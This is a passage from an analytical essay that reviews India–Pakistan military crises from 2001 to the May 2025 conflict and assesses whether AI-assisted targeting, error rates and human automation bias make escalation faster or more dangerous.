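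The army wanted the plan to bring a decisive result on the battlefield before the United States or China could intervene. Ladwig also finds an unspoken assumption that moving fast would keep India's own ministers from calling off the operations. Some officers believed that the gap between mobilisation and attack had given politicians time to lose their nerve in 2002, though the ministers had seen it as a chance to avoid a war.

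It is doubtful whether India ever adopted the plan. General V.K. Singh, then army chief, said in 2010 that "There is nothing called 'Cold Start'", though he added that the army had been improving its ability to mobilise. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* collects several such denials. Pakistan nevertheless used the plan to justify the short-range Nasr missile, a battlefield nuclear weapon. A plan to cut two weeks from India's mobilisation thus helped lower the level of fighting at which Pakistan might use nuclear weapons.

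A military option that is always ready can also be harder for politicians to refuse. Ladwig (2007), in *A Cold Start for Hot Wars*, predicted that political pressure to use Cold Start in a crisis would grow as the army got better at carrying it out. AI targeting could create similar pressure. But India did not send battle groups into Pakistan in 2016, 2019 or 2025, and each time it waited at least a week longer before striking than the four days Cold Start allowed.

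### Restraint after Mumbai, raids after Uri

On 26 November 2008, ten Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen who had come by sea from Pakistan began a three-day attack on Mumbai that killed more than 170 people. Indian leaders met repeatedly from 29 November to 2 December. By 3 December, the American secretary of state and the top American military officer were in the region. Nayak and Krepon list "playing for time" as a standard part of the American plan. They think it succeeded largely because India's leaders did not want to risk an open-ended war.

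People Sood spoke to in Delhi gave two other explanations for why India did not strike in 2008. Some thought that Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India. Others thought that India could not hit Lashkar's leaders and headquarters without killing bystanders. If the second explanation is right, better targeting might have led to a strike.

Pakistan expected an attack. Yusuf and Zeb report that it had already marked military sites in India and decided to hit them with conventional weapons as soon as India struck. Officials spoke publicly of responding "within minutes". Pakistan could plan to respond that quickly without AI because it had chosen the targets and made the political decision in advance.

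A hoax could have made the plan go badly wrong. On 28 November a man claiming to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened imminent war. The caller was an al-Qaeda prisoner in a Pakistani jail. Pakistan's armed forces took extra precautions, and hours passed before the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed the hoax. Because Pakistan had planned to retaliate only after an actual strike, not just a warning of one, there was time to find out that the call was fake.

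India changed course after militants killed 19 soldiers at an army camp in Uri on 18 September 2016. Officials considered short raids across the Line of Control, missile strikes on camps farther away, attacks on Pakistani artillery and the killing of militant leaders. By 22 September they had chosen the raids. On the night of the 28th, five teams crossed at points spread over more than 150 kilometres and returned before dawn without losing anyone.

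By Sood's dates, India took about four days to decide and six to carry out the decision. The local commander, Lieutenant General D.S. Hooda, had saved time by training teams and identifying possible targets before the attack. Faster software might have shortened the last six days, but nobody has published how much of that time India spent preparing and how much it spent waiting for a good moment.

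Afterwards India's Director General of Military Operations (DGMO), the officer who uses the military hotline, told his Pakistani counterpart that the operation was over. Pakistan denied that a raid had taken place and blamed ordinary shelling for the deaths of two of its soldiers that night. The denial spared its government public pressure to retaliate.

### Balakot and the reply next morning

Pakistan could not plausibly deny the next Indian strike. On 14 February 2019, a Kashmiri militant drove a car bomb into a convoy at Pulwama, killing at least 40 Indian paramilitaries. Twelve days later, Indian jets bombed what India called a Jaish-e-Muhammad training camp at Balakot, in north-western Pakistan. The jets spent four minutes in Pakistani airspace and left before Pakistan's fighters could respond.

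It was still dark, and Pakistan's leaders did not know what the Indian jets had hit. Yusuf and Zeb report that the leaders decided to wait for daylight. A reply within minutes would have come before anyone in Islamabad could assess the damage. Waiting mattered because Pakistan believed that the type of aircraft India had used could carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, and a nervous commander might have seen the raid as the start of an attempt to disarm Pakistan. India claimed to have killed more than 350 militants, but according to Yusuf and Zeb, satellite images later showed that the bombs had hit little more than vegetation.

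Pakistan's civilian and military leaders then agreed on a limited response. According to the Pakistani account, pilots were to lock on to five targets, photograph them and drop their weapons 500 yards away, to show what they could have destroyed. They were to do this in daylight and only in Kashmir. The fight that followed on 27 February was harder to control. Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot, and India shot down one of its own helicopters by mistake.

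India then threatened to fire missiles if Pakistan did not release the pilot, and Pakistan prepared to hit military targets in return. Each government told American officials that the other was preparing nuclear weapons. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, recalled that his staff needed "a few hours" to persuade each side that the other was not. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, announced on 28 February that Pakistan would release the pilot, who crossed the border the next day.

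### What filled the days before a strike

India usually decided quickly whom to blame. It named Lashkar the day after the parliament attack, and Jaish claimed the Pulwama bombing within hours. Persuading other governments took longer. India gave them a dossier on Pulwama on 25 February 2019, eleven days after the bombing and the day before the air strike. An analyst with better software could have assembled the dossier sooner, but India may also have timed its release to justify a strike it had already planned.

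Planning took longest in 2001–02, when India was moving armoured corps, and probably took much less time in 2016, when trained teams were waiting. The effect of elections is harder to assess. Yusuf and Zeb think the Indian election due in spring 2019 drove the decision to bomb Balakot. After the Mumbai attacks, India was also heading into an election, under a different government, but did not strike.

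Diplomacy sometimes slowed India's response and sometimes made it easier to strike. In 2002 and 2008 the United States used the delay to restrain India. In 2016 India avoided that pressure by not telling Washington about the raids beforehand, which required secrecy but not much speed. In 2019 President Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, endorsed India's right to self-defence before the air strike, and several other governments hinted that they would understand one. Outsiders had plenty of time to intervene in the twelve days before India's initial air strike, but few tried to stop it.

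### Skill or growing danger

Sood argues that once the initial violence was over, leaders on both sides "rather adeptly managed and contained escalation". A good deal of evidence supports this. India kept its aircraft behind the Line of Control in 1999, even though this put it at some military disadvantage. On 1 January 2002, while their armies were massing at the border, the two governments exchanged lists of their nuclear sites, as they do every year. Yusuf and Zeb, who disagree with Sood about much else, find no public evidence in any of the crises they studied that Pakistan took the steps it would need to take before using a nuclear weapon.

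The other view is that restraint in each crisis has not stopped the next one from starting at a higher level of violence. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) warns of a drift towards "ever more threatening and lethal military force". In 2016 Indian soldiers went a short way into Pakistani-held Kashmir. In 2019 Indian jets attacked Pakistan proper for the first time since 1971. In 2025 India's targets included sites in Pakistan's Punjab province. IANS's *From 26/11 to Operation Sindoor, India registered shift in combating terrorism* (2026) relays a report that presents the same sequence as progress, calling it an "expanded scope" of response.

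Yusuf and Zeb explain the rise as a "commitment trap". After India's government celebrated the 2016 raids as a triumph, voters would expect at least as much the next time. Pakistan's denial in 2016 also made the problem worse, because some Indian officials took it as proof that they could strike without retaliation. Pakistan's leaders then felt they had to hit back in 2019 to show otherwise.

The trend is real, but the steady increase covers only the three crises since 2016. Nayak and Krepon report that most American officials considered Mumbai less dangerous than Kargil or the 2001–02 standoff. Kargil also caused far more casualties than Balakot. Sood also accepts that leaders have not become less willing to take risks, so he and the pessimists disagree mainly about how far skill can be trusted to keep up.

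Luck probably explains some of what looks like skill. After Musharraf's speech of 27 May 2002, Mishra believed that the crisis was over. The next day Singh publicly called the speech "disappointing and dangerous", and Pakistan soon began blacking out parts of Kashmir because it feared air raids. When Stolar asked about the blackouts four years later, Mishra could not understand why Pakistan had ordered them. In 2019, Pakistan could send the Indian pilot home only because he had survived when his jet came down.

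There are too few cases to settle the argument. Yusuf (2018), in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, treated Kargil, 2001–02 and Mumbai as the only major crises between regional nuclear powers up to then. India's three waits of 11, 12 and 15 days all occurred under Narendra Modi, and another prime minister might be faster or slower. These figures also leave out attacks that India did not answer with force, such as the bombing of its embassy in Kabul in July 2008, which killed 58 people, and the assault on its Pathankot air base in January 2016.

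## The four-day conflict of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for about 88 hours, from the early morning of 7 May 2025 to the afternoon of 10 May. Crisis Group counted about 70 deaths. For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. According to Clary's Stimson Center paper, the two countries also attacked each other with drones for the first time.

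| When | What happened | Clock running | What the two sides dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April to 7 May | India plans its response to the Pahalgam massacre | India's political decision cycle: 15 days | Pakistan denies any part in the massacre |
| Early on 7 May | India hits nine sites; Pakistan's air force fights Indian jets | Exchange interval: a few hours at most | Pakistan counts six sites and claims six jets; India has confirmed no figure |
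| Night of 7–8 May | Drones and some missiles head for 15 places in India | Exchange interval: most of a day | Pakistan denied launching them |
| Morning of 8 May | India strikes air-defence radars | Exchange interval: hours | India called this a reply, Pakistan a new attack |
| Night of 8–9 May | A second, similar round | Exchange interval: hours | Pakistan again denied its part |
| Night of 9–10 May | Both sides attack air bases | Exchange interval: a few hours or less | Each says the other escalated first |
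| 10 May | Ceasefire | Political decision cycles in both capitals: hours | Each says the other asked for it |

### Fifteen days to choose nine targets

Most of the public detail about India's preparations comes from a television series that Discovery first aired on 15 August 2026. *Operation Sindoor Docu-Series* (IANS, 2026) lists the chief of defence staff and the heads of the armed services among the interviewees. Pakistan's army dismissed the series as "highly dramatised", according to Hindustan Times' *Pakistan army reviews Operation Sindoor docuseries with anti-India rhetoric* (2026). The Indian interviewees had an interest in making the planning look orderly, but their dates are specific and roughly match those in Ladwig's *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026), which dates India's decisions on targets and timing to early May.

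Modi first demanded to know who was behind the attack, his national security adviser recalled in Hindustan Times' *I want it immediately* (2026). Military planners listed about 34 possible targets and cut the list to nine, Shrivastav reports. They considered how easy each site would be to hit, how many people were there, whether senior militants were among them, and whether a strike would deter further attacks or kill bystanders. Modi met the military chiefs on 29 April. After hearing the risks, he apparently thought for 10 to 12 hours, and he approved the nine targets on 30 April. The next day the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, set the strike for the early hours of 7 May. Officers passed on the date on a slip of paper to keep it off phones and computers.

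India therefore took eight days to approve the plan and one more to set the date, then waited another six. Software could have helped with some of the work in the first eight days. The DGMO says his staff researched the 34 sites around the clock, and a program that counts people and vehicles in drone footage could have watched all of them at once. But he also says the most important question was how many targets would be enough to send a stern message, which is a political judgement.

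If software had cut the research from a week to a day, Modi could have approved the list on about 24 April, and India would have struck around 1 May if nothing else had changed. AI could have saved at most those six days in this period, and only if ministers were waiting for the research. Indian diplomats were also preparing foreign governments for a strike that week, and better software would not have sped that up.

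The six days after 1 May are even harder to attribute to targeting. The Indian accounts explain why the armed forces wanted to strike at night, but not why they wanted to do so on 7 May. Planning software might have saved a day or two if aircraft and missiles still had to move into position, but it would have saved no time if ministers were holding back for diplomatic reasons.

India's first official accounts did not attribute the choice of camps to AI. The Press Information Bureau's *Forging One Force* (2025), issued eight days after the ceasefire, says that several intelligence agencies confirmed the nine sites and does not mention AI. The army made its claims about AI five months later.

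India also used the fortnight to rehearse Pakistan's possible replies, according to Shrivastav. This may have sped up what followed more than any software did, because a government that has already discussed a possible Pakistani drone attack can respond to one the next morning.

### 7 May: the strikes and the air battle

Seven of the nine sites were close to Indian-administered Kashmir, and the army appears to have hit them with guided artillery shells and drones. The air force attacked the other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, with cruise missiles and glide bombs. Pakistan says that 40 civilians died, 15 of them children.

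Indian forces did not attack Pakistan's radars and anti-aircraft missiles that night. An air force would normally target these first to protect its own aircraft, but doing so might have killed Pakistani soldiers and made a strike on militants look like the start of a war. Pakistan's fighters and missile batteries were therefore intact when the air battle began.

Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian jets. Clary finds supporting evidence for up to four, and Ladwig thinks India lost at least two. The Washington Post identified wreckage in India of a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, types that Pakistan does not fly. India said only that all its pilots were safe, though Crisis Group notes that India's chief of defence staff seemed to admit losses in interviews at the end of May. In August 2025 India's air chief claimed that India had shot down six Pakistani aircraft, without publishing any images,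 and Pakistan denied losing any.

Indians also disagree about who ruled out strikes on the air defences. An Indian defence attaché told a seminar after the conflict that political restrictions had caused the losses, while senior commanders denied any political interference. Ladwig, writing in February 2026, found no direct evidence of an order against such strikes. The accounts released that August come closer to direct evidence. Shrivastav reports that Air Chief Marshal A.P. Singh recalled the prime minister's instructions as "terrorist camps, nothing more and nothing less". This suggests that the prime minister set the limit, though it does not prove that anyone asked to hit the radars and was refused.

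How Pakistan shot the jets down is unclear. One theory is that a radar aircraft flying well behind the front guided long-range missiles by data link, while the fighters that launched them kept their own radars off. The Indian pilots would then have had no warning until the last moments of the missiles' flight. Such a targeting cycle would have been very fast, mostly because of good data links, but it would have left the pilots with little time to react rather than the cabinet with little time to decide. Other analysts credit Chinese-made missiles fired from the ground, and Clary does not rule out friendly fire.

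In Clary's view, the conflict could have ended that morning. India had hit its targets, and Pakistan could say that it had inflicted losses in return. India did not retaliate for its lost jets, and the daylight hours of 7 May were fairly quiet. Pakistan's leaders had most of a day to decide what to do, and they seem to have concluded that the air battle was not enough to deter another Indian attack.

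### The drone attacks that Pakistan denied

That night, by India's account, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places in northern and western India. The military historian Adrien Fontanellaz, cited by Ladwig, estimates that Pakistan sent more than 300 drones on the first night and about 600 on the second. Many were cheap decoys. Their main purpose may have been to make Indian crews switch on their radars so that Pakistani listening stations could record the radars' positions.

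Pakistan's military spokesmen repeatedly denied these attacks until the last night of the conflict. Videos of Indian guns and missiles firing, eyewitness accounts and later debris are good evidence that something happened. However, Clary found no pictures of drone wreckage taken on the mornings of 8 or 9 May, so people in Pakistan had little evidence at the time to contradict their army's denials.

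On the morning of 8 May, India attacked air-defence radars in several parts of Pakistan and said it was responding to a Pakistani attack the night before. Pakistan probably had attacked that night, but its public had not heard about it and saw India strike for a second day without new provocation. The Pakistani army's chief spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that their government should have hit back on the night of 7 May.

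Pakistan's denial of its own attack in 2025 misled the Pakistani public about why India struck. It is unlikely to have misled Pakistan's commanders, who knew what they had launched. Although denying India's raid in 2016 had eased the pressure on Pakistan's leaders to retaliate, this denial increased it, because people now thought that India had struck twice and Pakistan had not responded to either strike.

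Because Pakistan's army denied its raids, India's reply looked unprovoked to anyone who believed the denial. India replied within hours, but waiting a week would have helped only if it had used the time to collect wreckage and show it to the world. Why the army denied the raids is less certain. It may have seen them as reconnaissance, or wanted to save its public retaliation for a moment of its choosing. On the evening of 9 May, its spokesman said that Pakistan had so far only been protecting itself, and that India would get its answer "in our own timing".

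### Lahore and Karachi

India described its strikes of 8 May as "in the same domain, with the same intensity as Pakistan" and reported disabling an air-defence radar in Lahore. Pakistan reported Indian drones at 11 sites and said a civilian had been killed. It acknowledged four wounded soldiers and partial damage to equipment. After another night of Pakistani drones, India said it had attacked four more air-defence sites and destroyed a radar. Pakistan said it had shot down 48 drones.

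India considered its response proportionate on the grounds that both sides had sent drones and its own had been aimed at military equipment. Pakistanis were more likely to compare the places the drones had reached. The drones India complained of had gone mainly to smaller cities, while Indian drones had reached Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest. Even a Pakistani who accepted that Pakistan's army had attacked first could reasonably think India's response disproportionate.

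Every radar destroyed also made India's next air raid safer, an effect that the word "proportionate" did not cover. Unlike the strikes on militant camps, the strikes on radars therefore gave Pakistan a reason to attack before it lost more of its defences.

This was mainly a matter of choice. After the losses of 7 May, the Indian air force had a strong reason to disable Pakistan's radars, some of which stood near the big cities they defended. India could have picked radars in less populated areas and accepted more risk to its pilots later. Domestic politics probably made the misunderstanding worse. Indian television channels were falsely reporting the fall of Islamabad and an attack on Karachi, which likely made it harder for Pakistanis to see the real strikes as limited.

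Speed played a smaller part. Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions, which home in on a radar's signal, let India find and hit the radars overnight, within hours of the drone raid. But nothing published so far suggests that India hit Lahore because ministers lacked time to consider how the strike would look.

### The American warning and the last night

On 8 May Vice President J.D. Vance said in a television interview that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he called Modi to warn of a high probability of "dramatic escalation". CNN reported that the administration changed its mind because of "alarming intelligence" that arrived in Washington on the morning of 9 May.

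The New York Times suggested that the heavy fighting of 9–10 May caused the alarm, and Crisis Group also describes American fears growing as the missile strikes intensified. But by CNN's timings, which Clary follows, Vance called before that fighting began. The times below are in Indian Standard Time, half an hour ahead of Pakistan.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 9.30 pm | Vance calls Modi |
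| 10 May, shortly after midnight | Indian air defences intercept something near Sirsa, 130 km inside India |
| After 1.40 am | India reports fast missiles heading for air bases in its Punjab state |
| About 2.15 am | Pakistan's spokesman says India has fired six missiles, all of which fell in India |
| About 3 am | India hits Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad |
| About 9.15 am | Pakistan's DGMO first tries to call his Indian counterpart |
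| About 10 am | Second wave of Indian strikes on air bases |
| 3.30 pm | The two DGMOs agree on a ceasefire |

Nobody has published what the intelligence was. Clary suggests that American agencies may have seen Pakistan preparing short-range missiles, but doubts that this alone would have changed policy so abruptly. Another possibility is a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear stockpile. The intelligence cannot have been the announcement that Pakistan's nuclear command body would meet, because that came later, on the morning of the 10th.

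The two governments also disagree about who fired first. India says it struck at least 11 military sites in response to Pakistani drones and missiles. Pakistan says it was responding to Indian missiles fired at three air bases, including Nur Khan. According to the Indian timings, Pakistan fired first by an hour or more. Prabhasakshi's *Shaurya Path* (2026) reports that the Indian analyst Nitin Gokhale says the missile near Sirsa was heading for Delhi, but he puts it at about 1.30 am, later than Clary's chronology does. Clary thinks the missile was plausibly a Fatah-II, one of the few Pakistani missiles with enough range, though the identification comes from the Indian press.

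There is no evidence of the six missiles that Pakistan's spokesman described. Clary offers two explanations. The spokesman may have been preparing an excuse for a Pakistani launch or, more worryingly, Pakistan may have mistaken signs of a coming Indian attack for an attack already under way.

Even so, both governments had probably decided on a bigger attack before either launched one, so the minutes and hours between the launches are weak evidence of how long leaders took to decide. The day after the ceasefire, the Indian air force's director general of operations said that drone attacks had convinced India's leadership to strike "where it would hurt". He was describing a response to several nights of drones, not to one missile at Sirsa. An attack on 11 sites with decoys and several types of missile would also be hard to arrange between 1.40 and 3 am. If the American intelligence concerned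 missile preparations, Pakistan too had made its plans by the afternoon or evening.

Leaders' choices explain the escalation better than speed does, and secrecy let each side believe that the other had started it. Vance's call also gave leaders some warning, about five and a half hours before the strike on Nur Khan. That was enough time for several conversations but evidently not for a change of plan. The warning may even have encouraged India to prepare its own attack, though nobody has published evidence of that.

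India's attack visibly damaged runways, hangars and radars, but not enough to put the bases out of action. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 Indian air bases, but India acknowledged only limited damage at four. Clary found no clear pictures of serious damage at any of them.

The fighting then stopped quickly, after American officials spoke to both sides and the DGMOs used their hotline. According to Clary's reconstruction, Pakistan's army chief agreed to pursue a ceasefire early that morning, before his staff could have known what their missiles had hit. This timing suggests that Pakistan had planned a certain number of strikes and stopped once it had carried them out. It does not fit the theory that wars end once battles have shown who is stronger.

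India may have worked in a similar way, with the dangerous difference that it aimed to deliver the final strike in any escalation. General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff during the conflict, has described this as a key principle, according to Hindustan Times' *Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…* (2026). If the timings in the table are right, India's second wave landed after Pakistan had begun trying to call. India could strike last only because Pakistan let it. If both countries followed Chauhan's principle, neither could stop, and faster targeting would bring the next strike sooner.

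### Three readings of the same four days

Clary concludes that both governments calibrated their attacks, though each sometimes surprised the other. They misjudged individual steps, but neither escalated several steps further than it intended. The limits they kept support this conclusion. Neither side is known to have sent crewed aircraft into the other's airspace. Ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir, where they did not try to hold new territory, and the two navies manoeuvred without fighting. Both governments also accepted a ceasefire after a night so confused that either could have claimed grounds for another strike.

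Decisions are easier to see as calibrated once a conflict has ended safely. If the missile intercepted near Sirsa had hit Delhi, the same Pakistani decisions would look reckless. Clary, writing within weeks of the ceasefire, says that the motives are uncertain.

Ladwig focuses on India's method, which he calls "bounded punishment": a series of precise strikes, close together, that adds to the pressure on an enemy while limiting how long the campaign lasts, how far it spreads and what it hits. It is more sustained than a one-night reprisal like the one in 2016, but it does not aim to destroy the enemy's ability to fight. Ladwig argues that it requires accurate long-range weapons, reliable intelligence and agreement between ministers and officers about where to stop. He does not claim that it produces lasting deterrence.

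The idea explains why India could expand its targets from camps to radars to air bases without attacking everything at once. Ladwig also treats speed as part of the method, since strikes in quick succession leave the enemy little relief. The weakness is that India could not limit the conflict alone, because Pakistan also had to understand which targets India was sparing and then agree to stop. Ladwig also infers much of India's intent from the pattern of strikes, which might equally fit a government that improvised after losing aircraft on the first night. He partly accepts this, calling the campaign a crisis-driven adaptation and not a settled doctrine.

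Other analysts think the main lesson is how little time leaders had. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* uses the term "systemic compression" for the way precision weapons, surveillance, drones and cyber operations give leaders more to interpret at once and less time to do it. It describes the 2016 crisis as moving over days and those of 2019 and 2025 as moving over hours. Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, argues in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* (2025) that the air battle left almost no margin for error. She adds that each strike is now a response to a whole history of mistrust as well as to the last attack, and that the best deterrent between two secure nuclear powers is to avoid responding impulsively.

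They are right that the exchange interval was shorter than in 2019. The last night, when drones, missiles and false reports arrived together, also fits the essay's description well. But the essay calls India's response in 2025 "immediate", although it came after 15 days. Its figure of 30 to 45 seconds is the time Pakistan's military had to identify an incoming missile. Ladwig also writes that the tempo compressed decision cycles "to minutes", but gives no example of leaders making a political decision that fast. Pilots and air-defence crews certainly had only minutes or seconds, but the governments had at least several hours before each large escalation whose timing is known.

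The public misreading of India's strikes on 8 May came while each side was still taking much of a night or a day to reply. If lack of time were the main danger, the worst misunderstandings should have come later, when the exchanges were fastest. Clary's account therefore fits the record best, though the last night is the strongest evidence for the pessimists.

### What AI changed

India's claims about AI, including the 94 per cent figure, mostly concern military equipment near the border, so AI would have been most useful in the artillery battle along the Line of Control. More than 50 people died there, plausibly most of the dead on both sides, yet the fighting attracted less political attention than the drones and missiles. If AI helped Indian gunners, its largest effect was probably in the part of the conflict that mattered least to the decision to escalate. Neither country has said which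 strikes relied on AI.

The radar-hunting drones are a less clear example, because a weapon can home in on a radar beam without any machine learning. They still shortened the time between finding a radar and hitting it. India's ministers had already accepted strikes on air defences by then, so the drones helped carry out a decision made for other reasons.

Automation probably did the most to limit the conflict through air defence. According to Ladwig, India's air-defence networks combined camera images, brief bursts of radar, intercepted signals and civilian reports into one picture. This let crews keep many radars switched off and still shoot down or jam most of the drones. If several hundred drones a night had reached Indian cities, Modi would have found it much harder to stop fighting on 10 May. Public sources do not separate AI's contribution from that of ordinary data links and old anti-aircraft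 guns.

AI also reached the public directly, through fake footage. Crisis Group reports that social media users on both sides passed off AI-generated and recycled footage as proof of military victories, often raising tensions. Such footage can put pressure on a cabinet within an hour. No one has shown that a targeting program did the same in May 2025.

On the evening of 9 May, better targeting might have changed the outcome. Suppose Pakistan was moving missile launchers into position, the Americans saw it, and India had software that could find each launcher within minutes. Indian commanders would have had several hours to destroy the missiles before Pakistan fired them, and a strong argument for doing so. Modi would have had to choose between striking Pakistan's missile forces on a warning and waiting to see whether Pakistan fired.

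## Mistakes when there is less time to check

Software that could find Pakistani missile launchers within minutes on the evening of 9 May would also have made mistakes. It might have marked a fuel truck, a decoy or a launcher belonging to a nuclear unit, and the officers approving its targets would have had little time to notice the error.

A technical mistake has to get through four steps before it becomes escalation:

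1. **Error.** The data are old, or the software misidentifies what the sensors picked up.
2. **Approval.** Someone signs off on the target without really checking it.
3. **Damage.** The weapon hits something the other side cares about a great deal, such as a nuclear site, a command post or a crowded building.
4. **Interpretation.** The other side assumes that the attacker meant to hit it.

Suppose Indian software matches a burst of radio traffic to a Pakistani rocket artillery battery that was at the same spot two years ago. A missile unit with a nuclear role has since moved in. An officer with forty targets to review before dawn sees a high-confidence label and a familiar location, and approves the strike. Pakistan's generals learn that they have lost a nuclear launcher and wonder which one India will hit next. A 2026 South Asian Voices article describes such a mix-up as a serious risk because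 rocket, artillery and missile systems can have similar signatures. This would be inadvertent escalation, because India intended the strike but did not intend to threaten Pakistan's nuclear forces.

### What 94 per cent accuracy would mean

The Indian army's figure of 94 per cent can at least show how quickly small error rates add up. Assume that each target has a 94 per cent chance of being right, that errors are independent, and that nobody catches them. India struck nine sites on 7 May 2025. The chance of getting nine such targets right is 0.94⁹, or 57 per cent, which leaves a 43 per cent chance of at least one error. In a campaign against 100 targets, the expected number of errors is six, and the chance of making none is about 0.2 per cent.

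| Accuracy per target | Chance of at least one error in 9 targets | Expected errors in 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 10 |
| 94% | 43% | 6 |
| 99% | 9% | 1 |

These results depend on each assumption. If officers catch four errors in five, the chance of a mistake among nine targets falls from 43 to 10 per cent. If the errors have a common cause, such as one outdated part of an archive, they come in clusters, so most nights would have no mistakes but some could have several.

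Most mistaken strikes would also hit nothing of strategic importance. Suppose one wrong target in fifty is a nuclear site or unit. The chance of hitting at least one nuclear target by mistake would then be about 1 per cent with nine targets and 11 per cent with a hundred. Nobody knows the true proportion, but the risk depends more on the length of the target list than on the first night's strikes.

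The 43 per cent is not an estimate for 7 May, because several intelligence agencies had confirmed those nine sites, while the army's claim was about locating guns and missile units near the border. The real error rate is unknown, partly because the army has not said what it counted as accurate. Accuracy would also change during a war. A Pakistani regiment that knows India is tracking its radios can swap them, stay silent or set up a decoy transmitter in an empty field. Outsiders cannot count the mistakes, because India has not published a list of targets and the results of striking them, and Pakistan has reason to hide its losses.

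### How often people follow wrong advice

Officers can catch errors only if they are willing to disagree with the software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily ordinary people do so, surveying roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy.

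After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten more. They had 7 or 10 seconds to look, and part of the aircraft was hard to see. In most rounds they then received advice. The researchers attributed it to an AI or a human analyst, and described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

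Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

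These rates measure reliance on the AI rather than automation bias, because changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is right. Participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but this is little evidence about time pressure because the analysis combines shorter time limits and hidden features into one measure of difficulty.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measures how often future officers follow wrong AI advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test as people in the earlier survey. The study compares them with 702 people from that survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the survey group 9.0 per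 cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the study's statistical model gives about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the survey group.

This is encouraging, and the gap remains after the researchers allow for the cadets' better practice scores. They suspect military training explains the gap but cannot prove it. Both groups also failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of software. That figure probably overstates the distrust, because it is so high that it seems to include people who had already answered correctly.

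The cadets may have done better in the test than they would in real targeting, because they gave their own answer before getting the machine's. An officer using a system like Maven often sees the software's label first. The test also put no lives at stake, and Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people overlook a threat when the software raises no alarm.

More accurate software may lead officers to check its targets less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. At 94 per cent accuracy, about one target in 17 would be wrong. After a long run of correct targets, an officer could easily stop looking closely.

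The best-known example of hasty approval comes from Gaza. South Asian Voices repeats a report that Israeli personnel took about 20 seconds to verify each target proposed by Lavender, a program that identified suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the targeting errors to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If they are right, slower checks under the same rules would not have prevented many of those errors.

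### Three Indian accidents

On 27 February 2019, during the air battle that followed India's strike on Balakot, an Indian air-defence missile shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter near Srinagar. Six airmen and a civilian on the ground died. That October, the head of the air force admitted it was a big mistake. According to Indian press reports, the helicopter's identification transponder was off and the missile crew mistook the helicopter for an enemy aircraft.

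Nothing published suggests that AI was involved. An Indian missile had killed Indians, so Pakistan had nothing to retaliate for and the accident did not add to the crisis. The greater danger was that Indian leaders might blame Pakistan. They were about to threaten missile strikes over a captured pilot, and blaming Pakistan for seven deaths would have made it harder for them to back down.

The second accident, on 9 March 2022, did cross the border. An Indian crew launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, from Sirsa in Haryana, and it came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It damaged buildings but hurt nobody. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* estimates that Pakistani radar operators needed 60 to 90 seconds to identify the missile and that their commanders then had two or three minutes until impact. India took days to acknowledge the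 launch and at first blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three air force officers, which suggests human error. There is no sign that AI played a part.

Pakistan protested but did not fire back. It was peacetime, only one missile had arrived, no warhead had exploded, and nobody was dead. CISS's *Crisis by Confusion* argues that casualties or damage to important infrastructure could have created overwhelming pressure to retaliate. It also reports that General Khalid Kidwai, who for many years ran the organisation in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, called the launch a deliberate test of Pakistan's response. A senior figure could therefore still believe the launch was deliberate after India had admitted a mistake and punished its own officers. More people would probably have agreed with him during a war, with other missiles in the air.

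The third case came to light only in August 2026, more than a year after the four-day conflict. General Anil Chauhan, the retired chief of defence staff, was responding to speculation that India had deliberately attacked the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha in Pakistan. Pakistan tested components of its bomb designs there in the 1980s, and the press often calls the site a nuclear facility. According to Organiser's *Kirana Hills in Pakistan hit during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), Chauhan said that a loitering munition had searched for radars around Sargodha, failed to find one in the time available, and "must have hit one of the hills". NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) reports that the weapon was probably an Israeli-designed Harop.

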